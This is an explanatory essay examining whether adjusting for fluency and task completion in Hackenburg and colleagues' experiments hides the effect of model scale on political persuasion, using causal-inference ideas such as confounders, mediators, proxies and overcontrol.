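# Whether adjusting for fluency and task completion hides the effect of scale on language model persuasion

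## How persuasion is measured and what it means to control for a variable

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write political arguments that shift people's opinions. Larger models have tended to do this better than smaller ones, but small models also sometimes write text that is incoherent or mostly off topic. How much of the larger models' advantage researchers attribute to size depends on how they treat these failures.

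Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, had 24 models write arguments of about 200 words on ten American policy issues, such as abolishing the Electoral College. The smallest model, Pythia-70M, has 70 million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts in training. Its messages were off topic and incoherent, according to the study's 2024 preprint, *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, a far larger model, wrote coherently and stayed on topic every time. People who read messages from the larger models agreed more, on average, with the position argued for.

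One might object that a fair comparison requires texts of equal clarity. When Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether messages were clear and on topic, the larger models' advantage was no longer statistically significant. One interpretation is that the larger models were no better at arguing and just botched fewer messages. Another is that their size enabled them to write clear messages, so the adjustment removes part of the effect it was supposed to measure. Hackenburg and colleagues wrote in the preprint that clear, on-topic writing "appears to account for" the advantage, which fits either interpretation. Only one published experiment appears to make this adjustment, and no published author seems to have used the second interpretation to criticize it. The case for that interpretation comes from general principles of causal analysis.

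### From random assignment to a persuasive effect

The study was a survey experiment that randomly assigned each of its 25,982 participants to one of the ten issues. It then randomly assigned 75% of them to read a message by a language model, 5% to read one by a human, and 20% to a control group that read nothing. For each person in the language model group, it randomly chose a size band, a model within that band, and one of the three messages that model had written on the issue. All participants then answered four questions about the issue on a scale from 0 to 100.

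The persuasive effect is a subtraction:

persuasive effect = mean agreement among people who saw the message − mean agreement in the control group

If the control group averages 50 and the readers of a message average 56, the message has an effect of 6 percentage points. Researchers don't need to know what any reader thought beforehand, because people were assigned to the groups at random. The two groups should therefore be alike, on average, in party, age, stubbornness and every other trait, and the message is the only systematic difference between them.

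The researchers did adjust these estimates for party, ideology and political knowledge, all of which they had recorded before random assignment. This is uncontroversial because a participant's party affects their answer but not which message they get. *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) classes such a variable as neutral because adjusting for it introduces no bias, though it can make the estimate more precise. In later experiments, described in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues asked people for their opinion before and after a conversation with a model. They adjusted for the first answer, which is a better variable for this purpose than party, ideology or political knowledge.

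The message each person sees is assigned at random, but a model's number of parameters and how clearly it writes are not. Developers chose the sizes, and the models also differ in training text, architecture and behavior. So the estimate for any one model, averaged over its 30 messages, is an experimental result, while the comparison between small and large models is observational. The relevant sample size for that comparison is closer to the 24 models than to the 26,000 people.

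Hackenburg and colleagues made the models more comparable where they could. They took most of them from families, sets of models that one developer releases in several sizes, usually with similar architecture and training text. They also gave the 22 open models identical instruction-tuning, a short extra round of training that teaches a model to carry out requests. They still caution that they observed size and clarity rather than assigning them, so unmeasured differences between models could affect the results.

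### What counts as scale

In this literature, "scale" means either model size or effective compute. Model size is the number of active parameters, those a model uses to process a piece of text. Effective compute is an estimate of the arithmetic used in pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It is measured in floating point operations (FLOPs), which are single arithmetic steps. Compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of training text. For nearly all the open models in the conversation experiments, it is calculated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in that text.

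The two measures can rank models quite differently, as these four from Hackenburg and colleagues show:

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Pre-training tokens (trillions) | Effective compute (10²¹ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 8 | 15 | 720 |
| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 | 4 | 768 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 | 15 | 6,300 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 | 3 | 1,296 |

Llama3-8B took almost as much compute to train as Qwen1.5-32B, which has four times as many parameters. Llama3-70B took about five times as much compute as Qwen1.5-72B, which is nearly the same size.

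Whichever measure they use, researchers usually enter its logarithm into the analysis. A logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so that going from 1 to 10 is the same distance as going from 10 to 100. In the single-message experiment the slope was 1.26 percentage points for each unit of the natural logarithm of model size. For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters, the fitted line therefore gives

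difference in persuasive effect = 1.26 × ln(N₂ / N₁)

The gain depends only on the ratio of the model sizes. The natural logarithm of 10 is about 2.30, so a tenfold increase in parameters goes with a gain of about 2.9 points, and a doubling goes with about 0.9. Moving from 0.7 billion parameters to 7 billion adds 6.3 billion, and moving from 7 billion to 70 billion adds 63 billion, yet the gain along the line is the same 2.9 points for both steps. "Diminishing returns" here means that each tenfold step brings the same gain but requires adding ten times as many parameters as the step before.

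In the conversation experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues used the base-10 logarithm of effective compute, so their slope of 1.59 points is the gain per tenfold increase in effective compute. The 2.9 figure is the gain per tenfold increase in model size, so the difference between the two doesn't show that size matters less in conversation. Making a model ten times larger takes ten times the compute if it is trained on the same text, but a hundred times if it is trained on ten times as much text.

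### Confounders, mediators and proxies

A slope describes how persuasion varies with model size. Concluding that size causes the persuasion requires further argument, much of it about which other variables to control for.

To control for a variable is to compare like with like. Take a question that has nothing to do with language models: does a college degree raise a person's wage? Imagine a town with 100 graduates and 100 non-graduates. Suppose a third variable divides the townspeople into two groups, and that everyone in group A earns $50,000 and everyone in group B earns $30,000. (The numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.)

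| | Graduates | Non-graduates |
|---|---|---|
| People in group A, each earning $50,000 | 80 | 30 |
| People in group B, each earning $30,000 | 20 | 70 |
| Average wage | $46,000 | $36,000 |

Graduates earn $10,000 more on average than non-graduates. Controlling for the group means comparing graduates with non-graduates separately within A and within B, and the gap is zero in both. Regression, the standard statistical tool for this, makes a similar adjustment for many variables at once.

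What the zero means depends on what the groups are. Suppose first that group A is people who grew up in wealthy families. Wealthy parents pay for college and also find their children good jobs through friends, whether or not the children have a degree. A causal diagram, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, would show arrows from family wealth to the degree and to the wage, but none between the degree and the wage. Family wealth is then a **confounder**, a common cause of the supposed cause and the outcome, and it creates a non-causal association between them. *Causal biases*, a chapter of course notes from the University of Oxford, ranks leaving out a confounder as the most common and troublesome error in observational research. The $10,000 gap was spurious, and controlling for family wealth rightly removes it.

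Now suppose that the people in group A work in offices and those in group B do manual work, and that the town gave out its degrees by lottery, so family background could not interfere. The diagram becomes a chain, with an arrow from the degree to the office job and another from the office job to the wage. Occupation is a **mediator** because the degree changes it and it changes the wage. The **total effect** of the degree is the whole change in the wage that the degree produces, through every path, which here is $10,000. A school leaver deciding whether to go to college would want that number. Someone who controlled for occupation would report zero and might advise the school leaver against college. This is **overcontrol**, adjusting for a mediator (or a stand-in for one) when one wants to know the total effect. Cinelli and colleagues write that an analyst who wants the total effect must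 leave every channel through which it flows "untouched".

The table and the regression are the same in both stories, so we can't tell from the data alone whether the zero is a correction or a mistake. We also need to know something about how degrees, families and jobs work. Timing is a useful hint, since family wealth comes before the degree and the job comes after it, but it isn't conclusive. Cinelli and colleagues give examples of earlier variables that introduce bias and of later ones that do no harm.

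In the second story, the zero tells us only what a degree is worth among people who hold the same kind of job. In a real town, even that estimate could be wrong, because people who reach an office job without a degree may be unusually talented, and talent raises wages too. Comparisons within the office would then set ordinary graduates against exceptional non-graduates, making the degree look less valuable than it is. *Causal biases* explains more generally that controlling for a mediator can block a real effect, and can also open a path that produces an association where no effect exists.

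A **proxy** is a measured variable that tracks an unmeasured one and need not affect the outcome. Suppose the town has no record of occupations but does have a list of who carries a staff badge. Carrying a badge doesn't affect pay. In the diagram, the chain still runs from the degree through the office job to the wage, and a side arrow runs from the office job to the badge, but no arrow runs from the badge to the wage. If 90% of office workers and 10% of manual workers carry a badge, then controlling for badges leaves a wage gap of about $3,600 among people with a badge and about $5,200 among people without one. The true total effect is still $10,000. Controlling for the badge partly controls for occupation, which is how Cinelli and colleagues describe this case. Someone could also wrongly conclude from the smaller gap that degrees raise pay through badges.

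### Three readings of the adjusted result

In the persuasion study, model size corresponds to the degree and the persuasive effect to the wage. The third variable is a score that Hackenburg and colleagues call task completion. A message scores from 0 to 3, with one point each for being legible, addressing the assigned topic and arguing for the assigned side. The legibility point measures fluency, meaning correct and coherent language. The score does not measure message quality, or how good the argument is once the message meets all three criteria.

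On one reading, the score is a confounder, like family wealth. Some models write clearly for reasons other than their size, and these models happen to be mostly large, so the unadjusted estimate attributes some of the effect of clear writing to size. Adjusting for the score then makes the estimate more accurate. This reading holds only if some factor affects both a model's size and the clarity of its text, or at least affects clarity and is correlated with size without resulting from it.

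The task completion score can also be interpreted as playing the same role as occupation. On this interpretation, more parameters make a model better at producing legible text on the right subject, and such text persuades people where garbled text does not. Size therefore affects persuasion through task completion. The drop in the slope after adjustment shows how size works, and the unadjusted slope remains the better estimate of its total effect. Hackenburg and colleagues tentatively favor a similar interpretation when they call task completion a "potential mediator".

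They are also consistent with the score being more like the staff badge. It may only be correlated with other things that larger models do better and that nobody measured, such as picking stronger reasons or anticipating a doubtful reader's objections. If so, adjusting for task completion also removes part of the effect of those things. A model that already scores 3 out of 3 could then still become more persuasive, because its arguments could keep improving after the score reached its maximum.

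## The experiment in which adjustment removed the advantage of larger models

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiment between April 9 and May 17, 2024, when OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were among the best models available. "Frontier model" below means one of these two.

The researchers preregistered their main analysis, meaning they filed a plan for it in advance. This stops researchers from trying many calculations and reporting only the most interesting result. The plan covered the link between model size and persuasion, but not the later analysis of task completion.

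### Models, messages and readers

The 22 open models, whose parameters anyone can download, came from five families (Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon) and ranged from 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Hackenburg and colleagues instruction-tuned the models on 10,000 examples of requests with good answers from the public dataset GPT-4 Alpaca. They wanted the models to attempt the task, but deliberately did not train them in persuasion.

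A pilot study with 2,325 participants compared four versions of Llama-2-7B, three tuned on different datasets and one tuned by its developer, Meta. The versions did not differ significantly in persuasiveness, so the choice of tuning examples probably matters little for a model of that size. The pilot did not test whether 10,000 examples are enough for a model with a hundredth of the parameters, so some of the smallest models' failures might reflect too little tuning as well as too few parameters.

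The developers of the two frontier models did their own tuning and have not disclosed the models' sizes. Hackenburg and colleagues assumed 300 billion parameters for each as a cautious lower bound, while unconfirmed reports put the figure at about 1.7 trillion. Their main result was similar when they assumed a trillion or more. They also considered whether OpenAI and Anthropic might have tuned these models to be less persuasive, which would make the largest models in the sample look weaker than their size warrants. They thought this unlikely because such tuning would probably damage the models' writing in general and because both models complied with every request.

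Each model wrote three messages on each of the ten issues, in response to three slightly different prompts, for a total of 720. The issues included work requirements for Medicaid, assisted suicide for the terminally ill and tighter restrictions at the border. All ten came from an earlier experiment, which had shown that people's opinions on them could change and that neither Democrats nor Republicans were already at one end of the scale. The human benchmark was ten messages from the same experiment, one per issue, that had already proved persuasive.

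Hackenburg and colleagues recruited adult US citizens through Prolific, an online platform for paid research. The participants were more liberal, Democratic and female than the US population. The researchers argue that if such people are easier to persuade, the estimated effect of every model would be too high, but the pattern across model sizes could remain the same.

Their way of assigning readers to models has a less obvious consequence. Each of four size bands received a quarter of the people who read a model's message, but the bands contained very different numbers of models. The assignment probabilities imply roughly these numbers:

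| Size band | Models | Readers per model | Readers per message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 to 7 billion parameters | 14 | 350 | 12 |
| 9 to 40 billion | 6 | 810 | 27 |
| 69 to 72 billion | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |
| Frontier models | 2 | 2,440 | 81 |

The experiment therefore had about seven times as much data on each of the largest models as on each of the smallest. Its estimates for individual small models are much less precise, and these models failed the task most often.

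### The advantage before adjustment

In the main analysis, Hackenburg and colleagues first estimated each message's persuasive effect relative to the control group, then combined the estimates in a random-effects meta-analysis. This method gives more weight to precise estimates and allows the true effect to vary across messages, models and issues.

For a model of average size (37.9 billion parameters), the persuasive effect was 5.77 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from 4.07 to 7.48. The two frontier models raise that average size a lot, since 14 of the 24 models have 7 billion parameters or fewer.

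The 95% interval around the slope of 1.26 is wide, as its conversion into doublings and tenfold steps shows:

| Increase in parameters | Gain in persuasive effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One log unit (about 2.7 times) | 1.26 | 0.65 to 1.87 |
| Doubling | 0.87 | 0.45 to 1.30 |
| Tenfold | 2.90 | 1.50 to 4.31 |

The data clearly support some advantage for larger models, but the gain from a tenfold increase in model size could plausibly be anywhere from half to one and a half times the best estimate.

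Individual messages varied widely around this line. Once the analysis had allowed for model size and issue, the standard deviation was 3.42 points between messages and 0.98 points between models. Persuasiveness therefore varied more among one model's messages than among models of the same size. The slope also differed by issue, with a standard deviation of 0.87 points. In their 2024 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues contrast affirmative action, where messages had small effects and extra size added little, with veterans' healthcare, where both the effects and the gains from size were larger.

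The main result held up under several checks. The slope held up when the researchers added a term for model family, which removes stable differences between developers, such as their usual architecture and training text. This partly guards against the possibility that better developers build bigger models. The slope also held up when they dropped Pythia-70M, the smallest model, whose messages readers were unusually likely to identify as machine-written. Pythia-70M also had the highest dropout rate, at 2.17%, though this was only eight people.

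Near the top of the size range, however, the advantage is hard to see. The fitted line implies a gap of about 4.7 points between a model with 7 billion parameters and one with 300 billion. But in Hackenburg and colleagues' direct comparisons, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4-Turbo were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, and no model significantly outperformed the human messages. Imprecise estimates may explain part of this, since only about 350 people read messages by Qwen1.5-7B. The true curve may also flatten sooner than the fitted line.

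An exploratory comparison of five curves supports some flattening. The best fit was a log-logistic curve, on which persuasiveness stays low for tiny models, rises through the middle of the range and then levels off. It beat the preregistered log-linear curve by about 9 points on the Akaike information criterion, a measure of fit that penalizes complexity. But when the researchers predicted each model's result from the others, the log-logistic curve's average error was only slightly smaller, at 1.40 compared with 1.47. Extrapolated, the log-logistic curve implies that a model ten or a hundred times larger than one with 300 billion parameters would be only about a point more persuasive.

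### Scoring the messages

A curve can't show why the larger models were more persuasive, and the reason affects what to expect from future models. Larger models may have used more emotional or moral language, or written longer messages with more information. Hackenburg and colleagues point out in the preprint that future models might do much more of this than current ones, and that persuasiveness could then keep rising despite the flattening curve.

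They therefore measured five features of the text:

- length, in words
- lexical variety, the number of different words divided by the total number
- readability, on the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which uses the lengths of words and sentences
- the proportion of moral language
- the proportion of emotional language

Task completion was the sixth candidate. A message earns each of the three points if it meets the criterion "for the most part", and legibility requires only correct spelling, punctuation and grammar. A dull argument with no evidence and a few typos therefore gets the same full marks as a brilliant one.

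Two of the researchers independently rated a sample of 200 messages, 190 by models of all sizes and 10 by humans. That made 600 yes/no judgments, and the two agreed on 581 of them, or 96.8%. A third researcher settled the rest. GPT-4 then rated the same 200 messages, and its answers matched the human verdicts 96% of the time:

| Item | Agreement between GPT-4 and the human verdict |
|---|---|
| On the assigned topic | 99.5% |
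| Legible | 97% |
| Arguing for the assigned side | 91.5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues considered this good enough to let GPT-4 score all 730 messages, the 720 by models and the 10 by humans. GPT-4 also scored the messages by GPT-4-Turbo, but the criteria were so easy to meet that any bias toward that model could hardly have made much difference.

The weakest item, which side a message took, is a bigger concern. GPT-4 and the humans disagreed about it in 17 of 200 cases, and it probably matters a lot for persuasion, since a fluent argument for the wrong side could push readers away from the assigned position. If such errors are spread evenly over the models, they can shift a model's average score by at most 0.085. That is very little on a scale from 0 to 3, but it is a larger share of the half point between 2.5 and 3, where most of the differences in persuasiveness arise.

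High agreement is also easier to reach when most messages pass, because a rater who always answered "yes" would usually be right. GPT-4 rarely disagreed with the human verdict overall, but the percentages don't measure how well it caught the failures, which distinguish one model's score from another's.

### What happened to the slope

Hackenburg and colleagues first used the six features to predict how persuasive each model was. Task completion was the only statistically significant predictor, and its relationship with persuasion was strongly nonlinear. They estimated that models with an average score of 2 or less were not persuasive at all, and that persuasiveness rose steeply between scores of 2.5 and 3.

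A persuasive effect of zero at an average score of 2 is surprising. A model that wrote 20 perfect messages and 10 pieces of gibberish would have that average, but if its good messages worked as well as other models' good messages, it should keep two thirds of the full persuasive effect. Perhaps most of the messages from a model with this score are legible and on topic but fail to argue for the assigned side, which also gives a score of 2. Or perhaps even the messages that pass all three items are weak, in which case a low score is partly a sign of poor message quality. Readers can't tell these patterns apart from the average score, but they could from the individual messages, all of which the researchers have published.

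Hackenburg and colleagues next compared task completion with model size. Larger models completed the task more reliably, though the relationship was again nonlinear, and both frontier models had the maximum score. They describe this relationship as a minimum requirement for mediation, because task completion could not mediate the effect of size on persuasion if it did not change with size.

Finally, they added the score to the main meta-analysis. In simplified form, leaving out the terms for variation between messages, models and issues, the two versions are:

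unadjusted: persuasive effect = a + b × ln(N)

adjusted: persuasive effect = a′ + b′ × ln(N) + c × task completion

N is the number of parameters, and b is the slope of 1.26. The adjusted slope, b′, measures how persuasiveness varies with size among models with the same task completion score. It was closer to zero than b and no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient on task completion, c, remained significant.

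The text of the article does not give the value of b′ or its confidence interval. Hackenburg and colleagues leave those details to a chart and the supplementary appendix. This omission matters because "not significant" could describe either a slope near zero or a sizable slope with a wide confidence interval, and these would suggest quite different things about the effect of model size.

The researchers say that they did not preregister this second set of analyses, which tested six features on 24 models. If none of the six were related to persuasion and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 26% chance that at least one would be significant at the usual 5% level. This is less of a concern for task completion, since it would be surprising if gibberish persuaded as well as readable argument. The suggestion that nothing else about the larger models matters is more doubtful,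 because with only 24 models, a real but modest effect of, say, message length could easily fail to reach significance.

### From preprint to journal

The June 2024 preprint and the March 2025 journal article report the same experiment and adjustment, but their interpretations differ in strength.

In the preprint's abstract, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage. In the introduction, they made the stronger claim that scaling up models appears to make them more persuasive "only to the extent" that it improves their task completion. In the results section, they described task completion as largely "explaining" the advantage, and the quotation marks around that word are their own. From this and the shape of the curve, they inferred an "imminent ceiling" on how much more persuasive larger models could be with messages of this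 kind.

The word "only" rules out every other route from size to persuasion, which the adjustment cannot do. The journal article omits the sentence. Hackenburg and colleagues now call task completion a "potential mediator" and state that their design "does not license strong inferences of mediation". They also say the score may be only a proxy for other, unmeasured mediators, a possibility the preprint had not spelled out.

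Their forecast also became conditional. They write that if task completion is a mediator, future models will gain little more from it, because the frontier models already have the highest possible score. The forecast covers only gains that come through task completion, and leaves open whether larger models might gain in some other way.

In the discussion section of the 2024 preprint, the researchers had already warned that mediation is hard to establish and that other, unobserved differences between models could confound both model size and task completion. They asked readers to hold the inference "lightly". The change was mostly in emphasis, as the researchers moved the caution from the end of the paper into the introduction and results.

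The preprint's boldest claim is that scaling increases persuasiveness by improving task completion. In that claim, task completion is a mediator, so the gain is still due to size. Hackenburg and colleagues do not say in either version that the larger models' advantage was spurious, or that the adjusted slope is the true effect of size.

The public summary could easily give readers that impression. Bocconi University, where one of the researchers, Paul Röttger, works, announced that the relationship between size and persuasiveness "disappeared" after the adjustment. According to the summary, the frontier models had no "rhetorical magic" and were just more likely to write a legible message on the right subject. An earlier sentence says that the answer "seems" to lie in task completion, but that hedge is missing from the later claims. In the experiment, the slope shrank and lost significance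 but did not vanish, and task completion was a potential mediator rather than an established explanation.

### Whether anyone else has made the adjustment

The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues appears to be the only study of model size and human persuasion that adjusts for whether the text was coherent and on task. The best evidence for this is a literature survey, *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024), which reviews experiments in which people responded to persuasive text written by a language model and now extends to October 2025. Its section on model scale covers several other comparisons and doesn't mention an adjustment for coherence or message quality in any of them.

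Most of those comparisons involve only a few models. Researchers at Anthropic found that newer, more capable models such as Claude 3 wrote arguments nearly as effective as human ones, while the compact Claude Instant 1.2 did significantly worse. Another team found that the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 wrote more persuasive justifications than the versions with 7 and 13 billion. With so few models, an adjustment like the one Hackenburg and colleagues made would be nearly impossible, because size and text quality would rise together and their effects could hardly be separated.

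In one study in the survey, researchers asked models to make a text more or less persuasive. The smallest model, with 7 billion parameters, was less able to adjust its language as instructed than the larger ones were. The ability to follow instructions therefore seems to improve with size even among models that write readable text. The task completion score cannot fully measure this improvement, because a mildly persuasive message could still score 3 out of 3 when the request was for a strongly persuasive one.

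Noels and colleagues include the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues and report its diminishing returns, but they leave out the adjustment. They also screened only the 250 papers ranked most relevant out of the almost 9,000 their search returned, so they could have missed another study with a similar adjustment.

The most closely related study, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), examines a different advantage, that of language models over human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed. It tests whether five linguistic features account for the models' greater success. In one analysis, the models' advantage on the compliance measure was 7.93. The five features together accounted for 6.20 of this, and the remaining 1.73 was not significant.

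This resembles the result for model size, but the remainder had a standard error of 3.57, which gives a 95% interval from roughly −5 to 9. The part accounted for by the five features was not significant either, though only narrowly (p = 0.057). The paper therefore does not treat the features as a complete explanation, and suggests that other, unmeasured aspects of the models' language probably contributed.

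Another comparison in the same paper found no significant overall effect, but adjusting for the five features revealed two significant effects in opposite directions. The features together raised compliance by 3.24, and the remainder lowered it by 4.58. Adjusting for features of a text can evidently make an effect appear as well as disappear, so we can't judge whether the adjustment was a good idea from the direction of the change alone.

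A size advantage also disappears in *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), but for a different reason. The experiment had AI agents try to influence AI judges rather than people, and compared larger and smaller models from the same family. Larger models were more influential overall, but most of their advantage came from groups whose members all ran on the same model, and it disappeared when the analysis included only mixed groups. In those groups, smaller Gemma and Llama models did at least as well as the larger ones, although small Qwen models had little influence on large Qwen judges.

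This changed which cases were counted but did not adjust for the quality of the text. Smaller models more often made a judge firmer in its original opinion, and *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* suggests that judges may have taken these models' weak justifications as evidence that their own opinions had been right. If human readers react the same way, a poor argument could strengthen the opinion it was meant to change, even when it is legible, on topic and on the assigned side.

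## Whether fluency, staying on topic and message quality can be confounds

A confounder has to affect both a model's size and how persuasive its messages are. Fluency, staying on topic and message quality are features of the text, and a model has all its parameters before it writes a word. The overcontrol argument against adjusting for such features starts from this order of events:

1. Developers settle a model's size before the model writes any messages.
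2. Greater size makes a model more fluent and better at following instructions about the topic and the side to take.
3. Messages that are fluent and follow these instructions are more persuasive.
4. The question is how much scale changes persuasion in total, by whatever route.

So adjusting for fluency and compliance removes part of the answer.

If the premises hold, task completion is a mediator. Cinelli and colleagues call this case model 11, where a cause X changes Z, and Z changes the outcome Y. Controlling for Z is overcontrol even if X also affects Y directly, so the argument doesn't require size to act only through task completion.

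### Testing the premises

Developers choose a model's number of parameters when they design it, before it writes any messages, so no property of those messages can be a common cause of size and persuasion. The back-door criterion, a standard test for a valid set of controls, excludes every variable that the supposed cause affects. Cinelli and colleagues also describe a more lenient test, which allows some of these variables if they are not on the causal path to the outcome. Task completion would fail that test too if size affects persuasion through it.

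Text quality can still influence which models researchers study. Hackenburg and colleagues selected popular open models. Large models cost more to run than small ones, so people have little reason to use a large model that writes badly. The sample might therefore include only the better large models but both good and bad small ones, which would exaggerate the advantage of size. Adjusting for task completion would reduce this distortion, but it would also remove whatever size really contributes to the task completion score.

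Size probably improves fluency and compliance. Larger models in the experiment had higher task completion scores, and pre-training may explain why. Models learn to predict text during pre-training, and their prediction error generally falls as they grow. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that this doesn't guarantee better performance on every task, since larger models do worse than smaller ones on some. But writing a readable paragraph on a given subject is close to what models learn in pre-training, so we would expect larger models to do it better.

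The evidence that task completion affects persuasion is weaker than it looks because it is correlational. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't randomly assign readers to clear and garbled versions of the same argument. The remaining support is mostly common sense, since an argument can hardly convince someone who can't understand it.

A mediator must be linked to both the cause and the outcome. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* found that the sentiment of a text was associated with compliance. But sentiment did not differ significantly between the language models and the human persuaders, so it couldn't explain why the models did better. Of the five features in that analysis, only the density of maximizers, words such as "absolutely", was linked to both the type of persuader and compliance. It accounted for 1.41 of the models' total advantage of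 7.93. Task completion correlates with both model size and persuasion, but those correlations don't establish that size affects persuasion through task completion.

Whether the total effect is the right target depends on the question. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, point out that one can judge whether an adjustment adds bias only relative to the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues begin their article by asking how much further scaling can increase persuasiveness, which is a question about the total effect, and their unadjusted slope addresses it. They introduced task completion afterwards to explore why larger models were more persuasive, and for that purpose it makes sense to hold the task completion score fixed.

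The overcontrol argument therefore shows that it is a mistake to answer the opening question with the adjusted slope and conclude that size doesn't matter. It doesn't show that the study itself contains a mistake. The adjusted slope is more relevant to forecasts about models that already score 3, because further scaling can't make them more persuasive by raising their score.

### Whether the score stands in for a real confounder

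A message has no effect on the size of the model that wrote it, but adjusting for its score could still be defended if the score carries information about an earlier cause of both size and persuasion. The developer's wealth could be such a cause. A wealthy developer might build bigger models and also buy better training text, which makes the messages clearer and therefore more persuasive. If researchers can't measure the quality of the training text, they might use the clarity of the messages as a substitute.

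Cinelli and colleagues show that a substitute of this kind can work. In their model 3, an unmeasured variable U affects both X and Z, and Z affects Y. Z is not a common cause of X and Y, but controlling for it blocks the non-causal path from X through U and Z to Y. But X has no effect on Z in model 3. If size affects task completion, controlling for the task completion score also blocks part of the real effect of size. The unadjusted slope then overestimates the total effect and the adjusted slope underestimates it, and we can't tell from the data alone which is closer.

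In *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable* (1984), the statistician Paul Rosenbaum identified two situations in which adjusting for a variable measured after treatment may be advisable. The first is when it is a plausible surrogate for an important unobserved variable from before treatment. For example, researchers comparing high schools might use sophomore-year test scores if they have none from before students enrolled. The school may have changed these scores a little, but they mostly reflect what the students could already do. The second is when two groups differ greatly on a later variable that the treatment should barely have affected, which suggests that the groups were different to begin with.

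In both situations, the adjustment is safest when the treatment has little effect on the later variable. Task completion is a poor candidate by this standard, because size probably affects it a lot. Rosenbaum also recommends checking how the conclusion changes under different assumptions about the treatment's effect on the later variable. In the persuasion study, this would mean recalculating the slope under a range of assumptions about how much of the difference in scores between small and large models is due to size.

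#### Model family and training text

Differences between developers are the most obvious possible confounder. A model family trained on little English text, for example, might produce less legible English at every size. But the slope persisted when Hackenburg and colleagues added their term for model family, which makes the slope depend on comparisons between larger and smaller models from the same family.

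This counts against the idea that task completion is mainly a proxy for differences between developers. If it were, removing those differences directly should have weakened the slope about as much as adjusting for the score did. Whatever that adjustment removes must vary largely within model families, along with model size.

The check isn't complete, because models in the same family don't always learn from the same text. For example, Qwen1.5-72B trained on less text than Qwen1.5-32B, though that difference would hide an advantage of size rather than create one. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured scale by the number of pre-training tokens, which predicted persuasiveness far less well than the number of parameters did. The amount of training text therefore probably doesn't explain the larger models' advantage, but its quality might contribute if developers chose better text for the larger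 models in a family.

#### Post-training

Post-training can change how persuasive a model is without changing its size. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports an experiment with 835 participants in which a model went through up to three stages of fine-tuning:

| Condition | Mean attitude change |
|---|---|
| Neutral control | 0.06 |
| Fine-tuning on conspiracy material | 0.10 |
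| The same, plus fine-tuning for persuasion | 0.18 |
| The same, plus preference optimization for persuasion | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 0.05 |

Preference optimization, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse answers, added almost nothing here to the result of the previous stage. But fine-tuning for persuasion was followed by a much larger attitude change than fine-tuning on conspiracy material alone.

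In the single-message experiment, this matters mainly for GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, the only models that Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tune themselves. If these two models got perfect task completion scores because their developers had tuned them extensively, some of the estimated effect of size could be due to post-training.

Leaving out the two frontier models would be a simple test. The family check may already have done something similar. If it counted each frontier model as its own family, the family term absorbed that model's result, and the slope was estimated only from the open models. In their later experiments on conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of scale separately for models they had tuned identically and models tuned by their developers, which addresses the same concern.

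#### How well one recipe suits every model

Tuning the open models identically removes one difference between them but may introduce another. Hackenburg and colleagues trained every model on the same 10,000 examples, going through them three times in batches of 16 and at the same learning rate, which controls how far each batch moves the parameters. They used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The rank, which determines how many parameters are added, was 64 for every model, so small models gained proportionally far more parameters than large ones. A learning rate that suits a model with 7 billion parameters may also be wrong for one with 70 million.

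If the recipe did work badly for small models, that poor fit would be one of the routes by which size affected persuasion under this recipe. It would not be a confounder, because it would be a result of model size. The researchers held the recipe fixed, so a model's size would have determined how well the recipe worked, which in turn would have affected how clearly the model wrote.

The concern is still legitimate, because the slope might be smaller if every model had a recipe that suited it. Researchers would need to retune the small models to find that slope. Adjusting for task completion is a poor alternative because it removes failures caused by a lack of parameters as well as those caused by the recipe.

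The pilot study is weak evidence that the recipe is adequate even for Llama-2-7B, the only model it covered. If the pilot assigned participants in the same proportions as the main experiment, only about 440 people read messages from each of the four versions. If their answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, a comparison between two versions would have a margin of error of about 3.3 points. The pilot could therefore have missed a difference as large as 2.9 points, the estimated gain from a tenfold increase in parameters.

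### Legibility, topic and side

The three items that make up the task completion score affect persuasion in different ways. Legibility and staying on topic seem to be preconditions. A reader can't follow an argument for Medicaid work requirements if the sentences make no sense or are about something else. Once a message is legible and on topic, making it more so may not help much.

This makes both items plausible mediators, but only over part of the size range. A very small model can become more persuasive by learning to write readable sentences, but once a model always writes them, any further gain has to come from something else. Messages with scattered mistakes still pass the legibility item, so if such mistakes make readers trust an argument less, adjusting for the item won't remove that effect.

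Arguing for the assigned side is more closely tied to how researchers measure the outcome, because they count movement toward that side as a positive effect. If a model argues for the opposite side, a more convincing message lowers its measured persuasive effect.

Some of the assigned positions made this error easy to make. Four of the ten are that the US should not do something, and three of these are close to double negatives: the US should not ban solitary confinement for juveniles, deny convicted felons the vote or decrease foreign aid. A model that misses the word "not" could write a fluent, relevant argument for banning solitary confinement. That argument would earn two points out of three and might persuade people of the wrong position.

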